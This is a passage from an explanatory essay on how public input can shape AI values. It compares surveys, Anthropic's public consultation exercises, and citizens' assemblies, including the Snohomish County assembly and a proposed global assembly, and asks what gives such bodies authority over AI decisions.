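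In a test of both versions, 982 people ranked new replies. When two replies had different scores, a given person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. But the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. A summary can therefore predict a group's overall preference fairly well and still often be wrong about individual members.

Anthropic has run larger exercises. According to its *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns and used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Both collected opinions but did not ask people to decide anything. In an earlier exercise, members of the public proposed principles for a model and voted on one another's proposals. The resulting list overlapped by about 50 per cent with the principles Anthropic had written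 itself.

### A citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, a small group of ordinary people study a question and agree on recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that organisers usually invite a random sample of the population and then hold a lottery among those who accept. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, on how the county government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 residents considered more than 50 proposals and approved 35.

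An assembly like this is closer to a group agent than a survey average is. Its members hear the same evidence, know their shared goal and accept a procedure for deciding what the assembly thinks. If two of the 35 recommendations had conflicted, the members could have noticed and changed one, whereas survey respondents have no chance to revise their average. Like a jury, the assembly is still a limited agent, because it normally disbands after reporting and leaves others to carry out its recommendations. A permanent assembly with its own staff and budget would be a clearer example of a group agent.

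However, being an agent does not give a group authority, since a well-organised criminal gang can be an agent too. Better reasons to defer to an assembly are that everyone had a chance of being selected, and that members heard opposing arguments and had to justify their conclusions to one another. *Habermolt* notes that people often regard assemblies' recommendations as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures. But most residents never agreed to let 40 people decide for them and cannot vote those people out. People who accept the invitation may also differ from those who decline, and discussion can move members' views away from the public's. This may leave members better informed but less able to claim that they speak for the public as it is. An assembly therefore has more authority if an elected body sets it up and must respond publicly to its recommendations.

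This condition matters when a company organises the process. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, objects that Anthropic alone decides what goes into the document setting out Claude's values, and that a very thorough document can seem to settle questions the public should still be debating. If a company can ignore an assembly's recommendations without explanation, the assembly is only advising it.

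Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its organisers would face the same choice as the developer with three countries. A lottery among all the world's people for 200 seats would give India and China about 35 each and the United States about eight, and Iceland would almost certainly get none. One seat for each member of the United Nations would give Iceland as many seats as India. A mixed system is possible, but someone has to choose it before the assembly meets, so the assembly's authority cannot come from the assembly itself.

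A global assembly would have more authority over some questions than others. It could decide how fast companies should develop AI, because the speed affects everyone and people cannot each choose a different one. It could also decide whether chatbots must explain the law to anyone who asks about divorce. But even a well-run assembly would have no good claim to decide whether Elena should leave her husband.
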